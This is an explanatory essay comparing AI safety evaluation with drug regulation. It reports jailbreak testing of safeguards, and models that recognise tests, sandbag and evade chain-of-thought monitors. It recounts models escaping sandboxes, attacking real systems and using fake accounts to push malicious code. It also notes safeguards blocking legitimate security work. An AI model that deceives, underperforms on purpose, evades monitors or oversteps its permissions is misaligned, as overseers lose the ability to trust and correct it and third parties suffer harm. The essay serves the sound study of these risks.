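| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
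| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Other results favored the AI group more clearly. Its members succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report.

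The trial could easily have missed an effect that matters. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and 150 people would have been enough to detect that difference. With so few completions, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. If a thousand people attempted something equally difficult, doubling the odds would mean nearly 60 more successes. A trial would need more than 600 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

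Experts had predicted a much larger effect. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with outstanding forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. According to Hong and colleagues, respondents forecast completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. This overestimate is a good reason to run trials, since the usual alternative is to ask experts.

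The participants' records suggest why AI didn't help more. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because it's easier to learn to handle cells by watching someone do it. The heaviest users of AI did no better at growing cells than the lightest, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Better models could eliminate the errors about sequences and materials, and with practice more people could make use of photographs.

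Better models already existed by the time the trial was published on 18 February 2026. Participants had mostly used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 arrived in the trial's final weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended. The paper cites a later model from each of the three developers: GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Eight days later, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reported a far larger effect on work done entirely on a computer. Novices worked on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets where experts had also been tested, novices with AI beat the experts. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the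 novices were not getting the most out of the models. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The two findings are compatible, because knowing the answer to a biology problem is different from keeping cells alive for weeks. They suggest that in 2025 and early 2026, AI made planning such work easier to a much greater extent than carrying it out. This is more reassuring if the laboratory work, rather than the planning, was what stopped people. OpenAI suspects that learning to work in a laboratory is one of the main obstacles for novices, and it treats Astra as High in biology because the model passed the warning level on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge. OpenAI calls this classification a precaution and says further laboratory trials might change the conclusion.

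Even a much larger uplift trial would provide less direct evidence than a drug trial. Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they measure harmless tasks instead, much as a cancer trial may measure whether tumors shrink. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But a determined attacker might work for longer than eight weeks or already know some biology. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

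### How testers attack safeguards

Once a developer has found a dangerous ability, or can't rule one out, the case for releasing the model depends on its safeguards. Astra has several layers of them. OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Separate programs, called classifiers, monitor the conversation and the model's internal activity for signs of danger and pass suspicious cases to another AI model for more careful review. OpenAI can also restrict or ban users who keep making harmful requests.

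The simplest test is to send the model a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra, without the other layers of safeguards, refused 91.5% of such attacks in cybersecurity and 98.2% of the most severe ones in biology, compared with 59% and 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI had generated the attacks to defeat earlier models. OpenAI took half of the test attacks from an attacking program it had not used in training, to check that Astra had learned to do more than recognize familiar attacks.

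Even at a refusal rate of 91.5%, an attacker who fails can try something else. If each new attack had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of getting past this layer at least once. OpenAI therefore also runs a test in which an attacking program adapts to Astra's answers over a long conversation. Astra passes only if it withstands all of a set number of attempts.

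Skilled attackers, human or automated, provide the most useful evidence. To interpret their results, a regulator would need to know how long they tried, what help they had, and what would have counted as a success. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks of Astra used about 200,000 hours of computing on a single A100, a common AI chip, counting only the computing used to run Astra itself. The search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to give some help with developing attacks on software, and OpenAI took steps to block them.

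Four outside companies that specialize in jailbreaking found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for breadth and severity. OpenAI considers how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocks and how capable the model remains, since some jailbreaks leave a model too impaired to be very useful. A jailbreak that worked on only one question might therefore not have counted.

OpenAI cares most about broad jailbreaks because someone making a biological weapon would probably need repeated advice, tailored to whatever had just gone wrong. This argument is reasonable for biology but weaker for cybersecurity, where one working attack on a widely used program could do great damage. OpenAI says it also tracks narrow failures that would help with an important step.

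If experts attack a set of safeguards for 3,000 hours and find no broad jailbreak, the true rate of discovery could still be as high as one per 1,000 hours, by the rule of three. At that rate, 10,000 equally skilled people who each spent an hour on it after release might find ten. A thousand hours of work at $200 an hour costs $200,000, which would stop most lone amateurs but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. Finding no jailbreak in testing is therefore evidence about how much an attack would cost. OpenAI expects that some broad jailbreaks exist for any model of this type, and aims to make finding them slow and expensive.

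The calculation assumes that later attackers will be as skilled as the testers and will find jailbreaks at the same steady rate. Most members of the public are less skilled, and they lack the advantages that OpenAI gave its testers. The outside companies could see which layer had blocked each attempt, and many of OpenAI's own attacks used Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules. If testers with these advantages find no jailbreaks, that is stronger evidence that the safeguards work. But members of the public also share what they learn, and a single new technique can make all the earlier testing a poor guide to how well the safeguards will hold.

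A safeguard that blocked every request would pass all of these tests, so testers also have to measure how often safeguards block legitimate requests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. OpenAI's own test found a higher refusal rate, 99.8% for severe requests. A refusal rate means little without the list of requests tested, because testers choose different requests and disagree about which ones should be refused.

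The small drop in the share of harmless requests allowed matters because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose that users send a million biology questions, 100 of them dangerous, and that the questions resemble SecureBio's. Astra's safeguards would stop 83 of the dangerous questions and about 47,000 harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's would stop 66 and 10,000. The stricter safeguards would therefore stop 17 more dangerous questions and about 37,000 more harmless ones.

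The effect on legitimate work is even clearer in security, where defenders often need to demonstrate that a flaw is real before anyone will fix it. When OpenAI asked Astra to write such demonstrations, it completed 2.4% of the tasks with the standard safeguards and 92% with the looser settings reserved for vetted defenders. OpenAI warned before the release that the new checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

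### Claims that developers can support before release

Before release, a developer can support some fairly exact claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. Later events can overturn some of these claims more easily than others.

| Claim | Evidence | What can overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this dangerous task | One success that others can reproduce, with a record of how it happened | Almost nothing, for that model |
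| It failed at this task with these tools and this much effort | Repeated attempts by skilled testers, on a version without refusals | Better tools, longer runs or further training |
| It raises novices' success at this task by at most a certain factor | An uplift trial with enough participants | A newer model, or users with more skill |
| Testers with this access found no broad jailbreak in so many hours | A log of the attacks and the criteria for success | A new technique, or a change to the model or its filters |

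Evidence that a model is dangerous stays valid much longer than evidence that it is safe. Even after the browser's maker fixes the flaws Astra found, Astra will still be able to look for others. If an uplift trial had found that o3 tripled novices' success, nobody would expect a more capable successor to be harmless, but a trial that found no effect provides little evidence about the successor.

It is hard to say how many months the other claims will hold, because that depends on events. On 29 September 2026, 26 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to its system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI had said that longer runs, among other things, might bring out abilities its tests had missed. Claims about jailbreaks can fail on the first day, so OpenAI keeps a team ready around the clock to deal with new jailbreaks.

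Fine-tuning, or further training, can weaken safety evidence in two ways. It can remove a model's refusals, which a developer can prepare for by testing a "helpful-only" version without them. On the three Critical biology tests for which OpenAI reports both scores, the helpful-only model did slightly better than Astra on two and slightly worse on one, so refusals probably did not lower Astra's scores much. Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, which is harder to anticipate. Hong and colleagues mention Biomni Lab, a system with specialized training in biology that makes far fewer errors in analyzing genetic sequences, the kind of error that held back participants in their trial.

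If a model stays on its developer's servers, a regulator can require new tests whenever the developer adds tools, loosens a filter or offers fine-tuning. Refusal rates and hours of failed attacks provide almost no assurance about an open-weight model, because anyone can alter it. The relevant evidence is what the model can do after a skilled team has removed its refusals and trained it for a dangerous task.

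## Testing how a model will behave on its own

A general-purpose model can pick up signs that it is being tested, such as an invented company or an oddly convenient password, and act differently because of them. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". A drug, by contrast, affects the liver in the same way whether or not it is in a clinical trial. Patients and doctors do know they are in a trial, so researchers hide from them who is getting the drug and who is getting the placebo.

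Developers and their customers now give models long tasks, along with access to code, computers and other people's data. A misaligned model might cheat, hide its mistakes or get around restrictions to finish a task, even when no user asks for harm. Testers create situations in which a model could do these things and count how often it does, but the count is a guide to real use only if the model would act the same way outside the test. Evaluation awareness therefore matters much more here than in a test of whether a model can break into a browser, because a successful break-in shows the ability whether or not the model knew it was being tested.

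A model could learn, without anyone intending it, to be honest only where cheating would be caught. Training rewards this habit if the program that scores the model detects cheating in some recognizable situations and misses it in others. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote similar behavior into the software of its diesel cars, which fully switched on the pollution controls only when it recognized the official emissions test. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road.

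### How testers measure evaluation awareness

The simplest way to check whether a model suspects it is being tested is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, and count how often it mentions the possibility. OpenAI's Astra mentioned it much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the AI news site Transformer. Astra also writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models did, so it may suspect a test more often than its chain of thought shows. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that this reduced the value of its own tests.

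Testers can also ask the model whether it thinks it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to come from a test. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Current models probably do better. But a model that can answer this question when asked may not consider it during ordinary work.

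Neither method shows whether awareness of being tested changes what the model does. To find out, testers have to alter the signs of a test and see whether the model's behavior changes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such an experiment. Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real system during an exercise that it repeatedly called a simulation in its reasoning, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the exercise was not a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater chance of doing real harm but still attacked, so a mistaken belief that it could do no real harm does not fully explain the attack.

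A little arithmetic shows how much awareness can cost. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction r of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test, and that it recognizes a fraction d of tests. Testers will then see misbehavior at a rate of

r(1 − d)

If d is 90%, 10,000 clean tests count as only about 1,000, and by the rule of three the upper bound on r rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If d is 100%, more tests don't help at all. Testers could correct for d if they knew it, but they can't estimate it from the chain of thought alone, because discarding every transcript in which the model mentions a test still leaves those in which it recognized the test without saying so.

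When a newer model does better on a test of behavior, evaluators can disagree about why. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed they were being tested. The scores can't settle this because either explanation would produce the same results.

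### Safety cases

A developer with many imperfect tests needs a way to show what the results mean together. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Buhl and colleagues proposed the same approach for AI in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024).

A company might claim that using a model as a programming assistant on the company's own systems will not lead to a catastrophe in the next six months. The claim would apply to a specific setting, which includes the version of the model, the computers it can reach and the people who check its work. The company might argue that the model could do serious damage only by hiding a flaw in important code, and that reviewers would notice the flaw. As evidence, the company could plant flaws in the code and report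 how many the reviewers found. If it later lets the model approve its own changes, the setting is different and the company has to make the case again.

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of argument a developer can make: that the model is unable to cause the harm, that other measures would prevent it from doing so, or that it can be trusted not to try. The paper also considers relying on the judgment of AI advisers that have proved credible. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a small example, in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment. However, a reviewer with much the same training as the models under review may have the same faults.

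Evaluation awareness weakens these arguments to different degrees:

- Inability rests on capability evaluations, in which the model fails at dangerous tasks. Awareness matters only if the model fails on purpose. But the argument expires as models improve, and a developer cannot reuse it for a model that succeeds.
- Prevention rests on monitors, access limits and human review. Testers can tell the model to attack them, so they don't need to fool it about being in a test. They do need it to try hard.
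- Trust rests mainly on how the model behaves when it could do harm and doesn't. If the model recognizes the tests, most of this evidence loses its value.

OpenAI tested part of a prevention argument in this way before releasing Astra. It reported that models of Astra's class could evade the programs that monitor their chains of thought when instructed to. The company found no sign that they were hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, which suggested that evasion might be limited to tasks needing less reasoning. It also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Because this finding supports trusting the model, evaluation awareness makes it more doubtful than the finding that models could evade the monitors. OpenAI concluded that it needed ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at the company,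 told Transformer that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now".

### From "very low" to "low"

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined whether Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. They rated the risk as very low but not completely negligible. They avoided the term "safety case" because they were estimating the level of risk, not arguing that it met a limit set in advance. Opus 4 went on sale in May and the report came out at the end of October, so it was not evidence for a release decision.

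The report covers nine routes to catastrophe. For example, Opus 4 might hold back effort on safety research, hide flaws in code, poison the training data of later models, copy itself out of the company's control, or distort decisions inside a government. Bowman and colleagues argued that all nine were less likely because Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next. They did not think these claims were enough by themselves, so they also assessed each route separately, including its safeguards.

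METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the rating. The reviewers had read an unredacted version of the report and a critique by an internal Anthropic team, and had seen sample data from earlier tests. They also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not penalized the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought. This matters because a model penalized for writing about misconduct may simply stop writing about it. Anthropic first replied that any such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report. An outside reviewer who had read only the finished report would probably not have found this. METR also wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees separately, but had managed to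 interview only one.

Bowman and colleagues had argued that Opus 4 could hardly conceal a bad motive everywhere, because it would have to plan the concealment without writing anything down. METR replied that concealment might need no planning, because training could make it a habit. Training could also make recognizing tests a habit. METR therefore thought Anthropic was too confident in ruling out that evaluation awareness had compromised its alignment assessment, the tests and audits it used to look for misaligned behavior.

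Anthropic also pointed to trials in which auditors had found a hidden flaw that the company had deliberately trained into a model. METR was not surprised that the auditors succeeded, because the flaws were broad, common and easy to trigger. Success in these trials therefore did not show that auditors would find subtler flaws. METR still agreed that the risk was low, largely because Opus 4 had limited abilities and because of experience with earlier models.

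In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Its main disagreement was once more about the alignment assessment. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it knew of minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed, so there could be more. It would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents. Such a record is a sensible reason to believe that a model is fairly safe, but it is not available before the model is released.

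An argument from the absence of incidents also depends on someone noticing any that occur. In January 2026, before Opus 4.6 was released, an early version of it gained unauthorized access to a real outside system during a test, and Anthropic did not find out until August. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three such incidents, but the search missed the set that contained this one, according to Anthropic. In 2025, METR had recommended that the company put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents if it wanted to use their absence as evidence.

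Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This larger search is much better evidence than the first, but finding four known incidents is a small test of a search method. If the method missed half of all such incidents, it would still find all four about 6% of the time. At 95% confidence, the miss rate could be as high as 53%.

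By then, Anthropic had raised its risk rating from very low to low because of uncertainty after the incidents. The new rating appeared in its August risk report, which mainly covers Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic's argument had also become more elaborate, with eight claims, several of them divided into parts. Among other things, it argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that it would very probably have noticed severe misalignment that was present in all situations, and that safeguards would probably stop milder misalignment from causing catastrophic harm.

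Four kinds of evidence support the second of these claims: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, a review of how Anthropic trained these particular models, and the alignment assessment. Anthropic judged hidden, pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each kind alone, and "very unlikely" based on all four together. Combining them is reasonable if they can fail independently. But much of what Anthropic knows about its earlier models comes from similar assessments, and models that recognize tests could undermine both those assessments and the new one.

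Suppose there is a 10% chance before the assessment that a model is badly misaligned, and that an aligned model always passes. If a misaligned model would pass one time in ten, a pass reduces the chance to about 1%. If it would pass half the time because it often recognizes the tests, the chance falls only to about 5%. If it would always pass, the chance stays at 10%. These numbers are invented, but a developer would need to know the real pass rate for misaligned models to work out how much a pass lowers the risk, and deliberately flawed models provide only a rough estimate of that rate. The safeguards are not a strong second defense. Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that they would prevent a catastrophe if pervasive misalignment did exist.

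Jurkovic and colleagues published METR's review of this argument on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

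If a model cannot carry out a complicated plan without getting caught, the risk is low whatever its goals are, so reviewers can agree with a rating of "low" without agreeing that anyone has shown the goals to be good. But if Anthropic's methods would have produced the same rating for a riskier model, the rating is weak evidence. METR's review was also fairly light. It relied entirely on the internal version of the report, without the questions and further evidence that had uncovered the mistake about training in 2025, so METR was judging Anthropic's written case more than everything the company knew.

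According to thezvi's commentary on the August report, the problems Anthropic later disclosed included considerable grading pressure on chains of thought and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. The grading pressure makes written reasoning less trustworthy, and the lack of monitoring is a gap in prevention.

METR relied most on models' inability, which is becoming harder to show. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because its models had outgrown its best task-based tests. METR had much greater access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that this risk had been low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the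 company's early warning threshold. Readers can check only part of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR has agreed with Anthropic's rating every time. This is some evidence that the arguments are good enough in practice, because METR had private evidence and criticized the company freely. But they could still both be wrong, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

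### Covert underperformance

A model can also mislead its developer by deliberately doing worse work than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging on safety research was the first of the nine routes to catastrophe in Anthropic's pilot report. METR agreed that this route added little to the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4 but disputed two of Anthropic's arguments about sandbagging.

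Anthropic argued that pretending to be weak, or sandbagging, would rarely help a misaligned model, because the company would use a more reliable model more widely, giving it more opportunities for sabotage. METR replied that a model might gain by hiding its abilities, or by misleading researchers about the long-term trend, while it waited for a better opportunity. Anthropic also thought that training Opus 4 to perform reliably would have made sandbagging very difficult. METR pointed out that if this training had concentrated on short tasks, it would have done less to prevent sandbagging on long ones.

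Sandbagging could also corrupt the evidence for other claims. If a model is asked to build an attack on a monitor and secretly does a bad job, its developer may conclude that the monitor is strong and say so in a safety case. An open refusal would do less damage, because the staff would know the work was unfinished.

A monitor that looks at one task at a time would have trouble detecting a model that deliberately fails at safety research, since a deliberate failure can look just like an ordinary mistake. A developer could instead give the model many similar tasks, presenting half as safety research and half as ordinary programming. Suppose the model completes 50% of the tasks presented as ordinary programming but only 40% of those presented as safety research. If the tasks are independent, the developer would need nearly 400 of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. As in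 a controlled drug trial, the developer could see that one group did worse without knowing the cause of any single failure. But the developer would have to guess which difference in presentation matters, and the test would miss a model that held back equally on everything.

### Harm before release

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them. They compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The AI agents took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system was responsible before it knew which model was involved.

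OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the breach to an internal cybersecurity test and concludes that the guardrails OpenAI uses in its products would have flagged it as unsafe. The models being tested therefore had weaker safeguards than the models customers use. Testers often have to switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do, so the test environment has to contain the model when it is most dangerous. OpenAI's plans after the incident included tighter limits on network access and more monitoring of its research systems.

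Anthropic's four incidents also happened in cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic judged Claude's actions misaligned but narrow, because the models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given. That limits what the incidents reveal about the models' goals, but the actions still affected real systems and their owners. The incidents also complicate the usual remedy for evaluation awareness, which is to make tests more realistic, because a model that learns that realistic surroundings are usually fake may treat real ones as fake too.

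OpenAI responded partly by building a test based on the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to OpenAI. But Astra also mentions being in tests much more often than Sol does, so some of the difference could come from Astra recognizing that it was being tested.

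A safety review just before release would have come too late for Hugging Face, and a model that its developer keeps for itself, such as Anthropic's Model 2, would never get one. An agent working inside a developer may be able to change the code that trains the next model or the monitors meant to catch it, which customers' agents can't do. Between February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot study of this kind of risk with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The study concentrated on rogue deployments, in which AI agents run without their developer's knowledge or control.

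The FDA sees a drug's laboratory and animal results before the first human trial. The equivalent for a frontier model would be for the developer to complete a safety case for testing and internal use before connecting the model to tools or giving it to staff. Anthropic says it does its own review before deploying a model internally.

A case at that stage could not rely much on trust, because the developer would have had little time to observe the model, and further training might change it. Evidence of inability would also be limited. Prevention is more promising, because engineers can test much of it without the new model. For example, they can use an older model to attack the monitors and check which files and accounts an agent could reach. In Anthropic's four incidents, someone could have found the mistake by trying to open a public website from inside the test environment.

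## Detecting harm after release

Drug regulators expect trials to miss some harms, so after a drug goes on sale they collect reports of suspected side effects, search insurance and medical records, and order companies to run further studies. AI developers can watch people use their product far more closely than any drug company can, but they rarely see the injuries that result.

### Reports of suspected side effects

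Doctors and patients who suspect that a drug has caused harm can report it to the FDA. Most have no duty to do so, but drug companies must pass on the reports they receive, within 15 days if a reaction is both serious and unexpected. In March 2026 the agency began moving these reports into a single database, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. According to the FDA, the seven databases it replaces received about 6 million reports a year, on products from vaccines to animal food. The launch did not change what companies must report (Morgan Lewis, *Adverse Events Centralized*, 2026).

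The reports can't show how often a side effect occurs. They include cases that nobody has confirmed and leave out most of the real ones. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, cite an estimate that doctors and patients fail to report more than 90% of serious reactions. The database also doesn't record how many people took the drug without trouble. Analysts get around this by comparing shares of reports, which they sort into four groups:

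| | Reports that mention the event | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| This drug | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio is the event's share of the reports on this drug, divided by its share of the reports on all other drugs:

[a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]

Suppose a regulator has 1,000 reports on a new drug, and 20 of them mention hepatitis. Of 200,000 reports on all other drugs, 1,000 mention it. The ratio is (20/1,000) / (1,000/200,000) = 0.02/0.005 = 4, so reports on this drug mention hepatitis four times as often as reports on the others.

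*Signal mining of botulinum toxin type A adverse events* gives a common rule under which the result counts as a signal if there are at least three such reports, the ratio is at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what chance alone would produce, and is about 44 here. The British drug regulator uses the same ratio, according to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*.

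A signal is a reason to investigate and does not prove that the drug caused anything. Suppose the drug is harmless to the liver, and 5 of its 1,000 reports mention hepatitis, the same share as for other drugs. A newspaper then runs a story about the drug and hepatitis, and 15 more doctors each report a case they would otherwise have attributed to something else. These extra reports raise the ratio from 1 to 3.9.

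The illness that a drug treats, or another drug the patient takes, can also produce a signal. In July 2023, the FDA began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts in people taking GLP-1 drugs, a group of diabetes and weight-loss drugs that includes Wegovy (FDA, 2026). Individual trials had too few cases to show whether the drugs raised the risk, so the agency pooled 91 trials with 107,910 patients. It also used insurance records of 2.2 million people with diabetes to compare those who had started a GLP-1 drug with those who had started a different kind of diabetes drug. Neither study found an increased risk. In January 2026, the agency asked companies to remove a warning about suicide from three of the drugs, which had carried it since approval because of experience with older weight-loss medicines. The agency took two and a half years to reach this decision, longer than most frontier models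 stay in use.

### What the reports missed about rofecoxib

Voluntary reports work best for harms that are rare and distinctive. Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, is unusual in teenage boys, so a doctor who sees a case a few days after a vaccination has good reason to suspect the vaccine. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how such reports helped to reveal that COVID-19 vaccines occasionally cause myocarditis, and led to a warning and new dosing advice for boys aged 12 to 17.

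Rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx from 1999, made heart attacks more common in older people with arthritis. Heart attacks were not rare in this group to begin with, and those caused by the drug looked like any others. If a drug raises the yearly risk from 1% to 1.5%, a doctor with 100 patients on it should expect one or two heart attacks a year instead of one, and would have little reason to report any of them.

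Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, examined when the harm from rofecoxib could have been detected. In the World Health Organization's database, the first report of a heart attack with rofecoxib as a suspected cause dates from the end of 2003. The signal crossed the alert threshold in the last quarter of 2004, but the manufacturer had already withdrawn the drug that September, after a trial confirmed the danger. Doctors and patients mostly reported the harm only after they knew about it. The database eventually held 2,422 reports, and 93% concerned heart attacks that had happened before the withdrawal.

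Health records list both the prescription and the heart attack, even if no doctor suspects a connection. Patadia and colleagues searched databases covering 30 million Europeans. By the third quarter of 2000, heart attacks were 4.5 times as common among people taking rofecoxib as among people who weren't. The databases showed this four years before the reports did, but that comparison overstates the databases' advantage. The method did not correct for other differences between the two groups, and people who need arthritis drugs tend to be older and sicker. Researchers would also have had to wait six months to a year for the data.

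Moslemzadeh and colleagues dealt with the first problem more carefully, using the records of British family doctors. In one analysis, they compared patients who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar patients who had not, and checked who was taking rofecoxib at the time. This would have revealed the danger after three years on the market. A second analysis, a case-crossover study, compared each patient with the same person at an earlier time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as sex or family history. If rofecoxib is harmless, patients should be no more likely to have been taking it in the three months before a heart attack than in earlier three-month periods. This analysis gave a signal after two years, with the risk nearly four times as high (95% interval 1.9 to 8.3).

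Over the whole period, the estimated increase in risk was 18% with the first method and 83% with the second. Health records can therefore reveal a harm long before anyone can say how large it is. Moslemzadeh and colleagues suggest that rofecoxib might have caused 1.3 million additional heart attacks and strokes worldwide, based on applying the excess from one trial, 16 per 1,000 patients, to all 80 million users. The true number is probably much lower, because doctors also prescribed the drug for short-term pain, and those patients took it for much less time than the people in the trial.

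Earlier detection might not have been enough. In 2000, a trial had already found that 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on an older painkiller, naproxen. The prevailing explanation was that naproxen protected the heart, and the label did not warn of heart attacks and strokes until April 2002.

In 2007, Congress told FDA to build a system for searching health records, and in 2016 the agency announced that the system, Sentinel, was running at full scale, according to FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access*. Sentinel now receives new data on about 139 million people. The records stay with the insurers and health systems that own them. FDA sends them a question, and each owner searches its own records and returns the results without patients' identities. Since 2016, more than 120 drug studies using Sentinel have contributed to FDA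 actions or discussions, according to Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel*.

FDA's *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2019) explains that the law lets the agency order a company to study a serious risk only if it finds that reports and Sentinel would be insufficient. To require a clinical trial, the agency must also find that a study without one would be insufficient. The order comes with a timetable, but companies have often finished such studies late.

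### What developers can and cannot see

A developer that runs a model on its own servers handles every request and can keep a record of it, whereas a drug company does not see patients take its pills. If the developer becomes worried about a use that nobody considered before release, it can have another model search months of past conversations for examples. Anthropic's Clio system sorts conversations into topics, and Weidinger and colleagues see promise in using such data to write more realistic tests.

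Developers can also run randomized experiments after release by giving a new version to a random sample of users, leaving the others on the old one, and comparing the two groups within days. A drug company would need a new trial with new patients to get comparable evidence.

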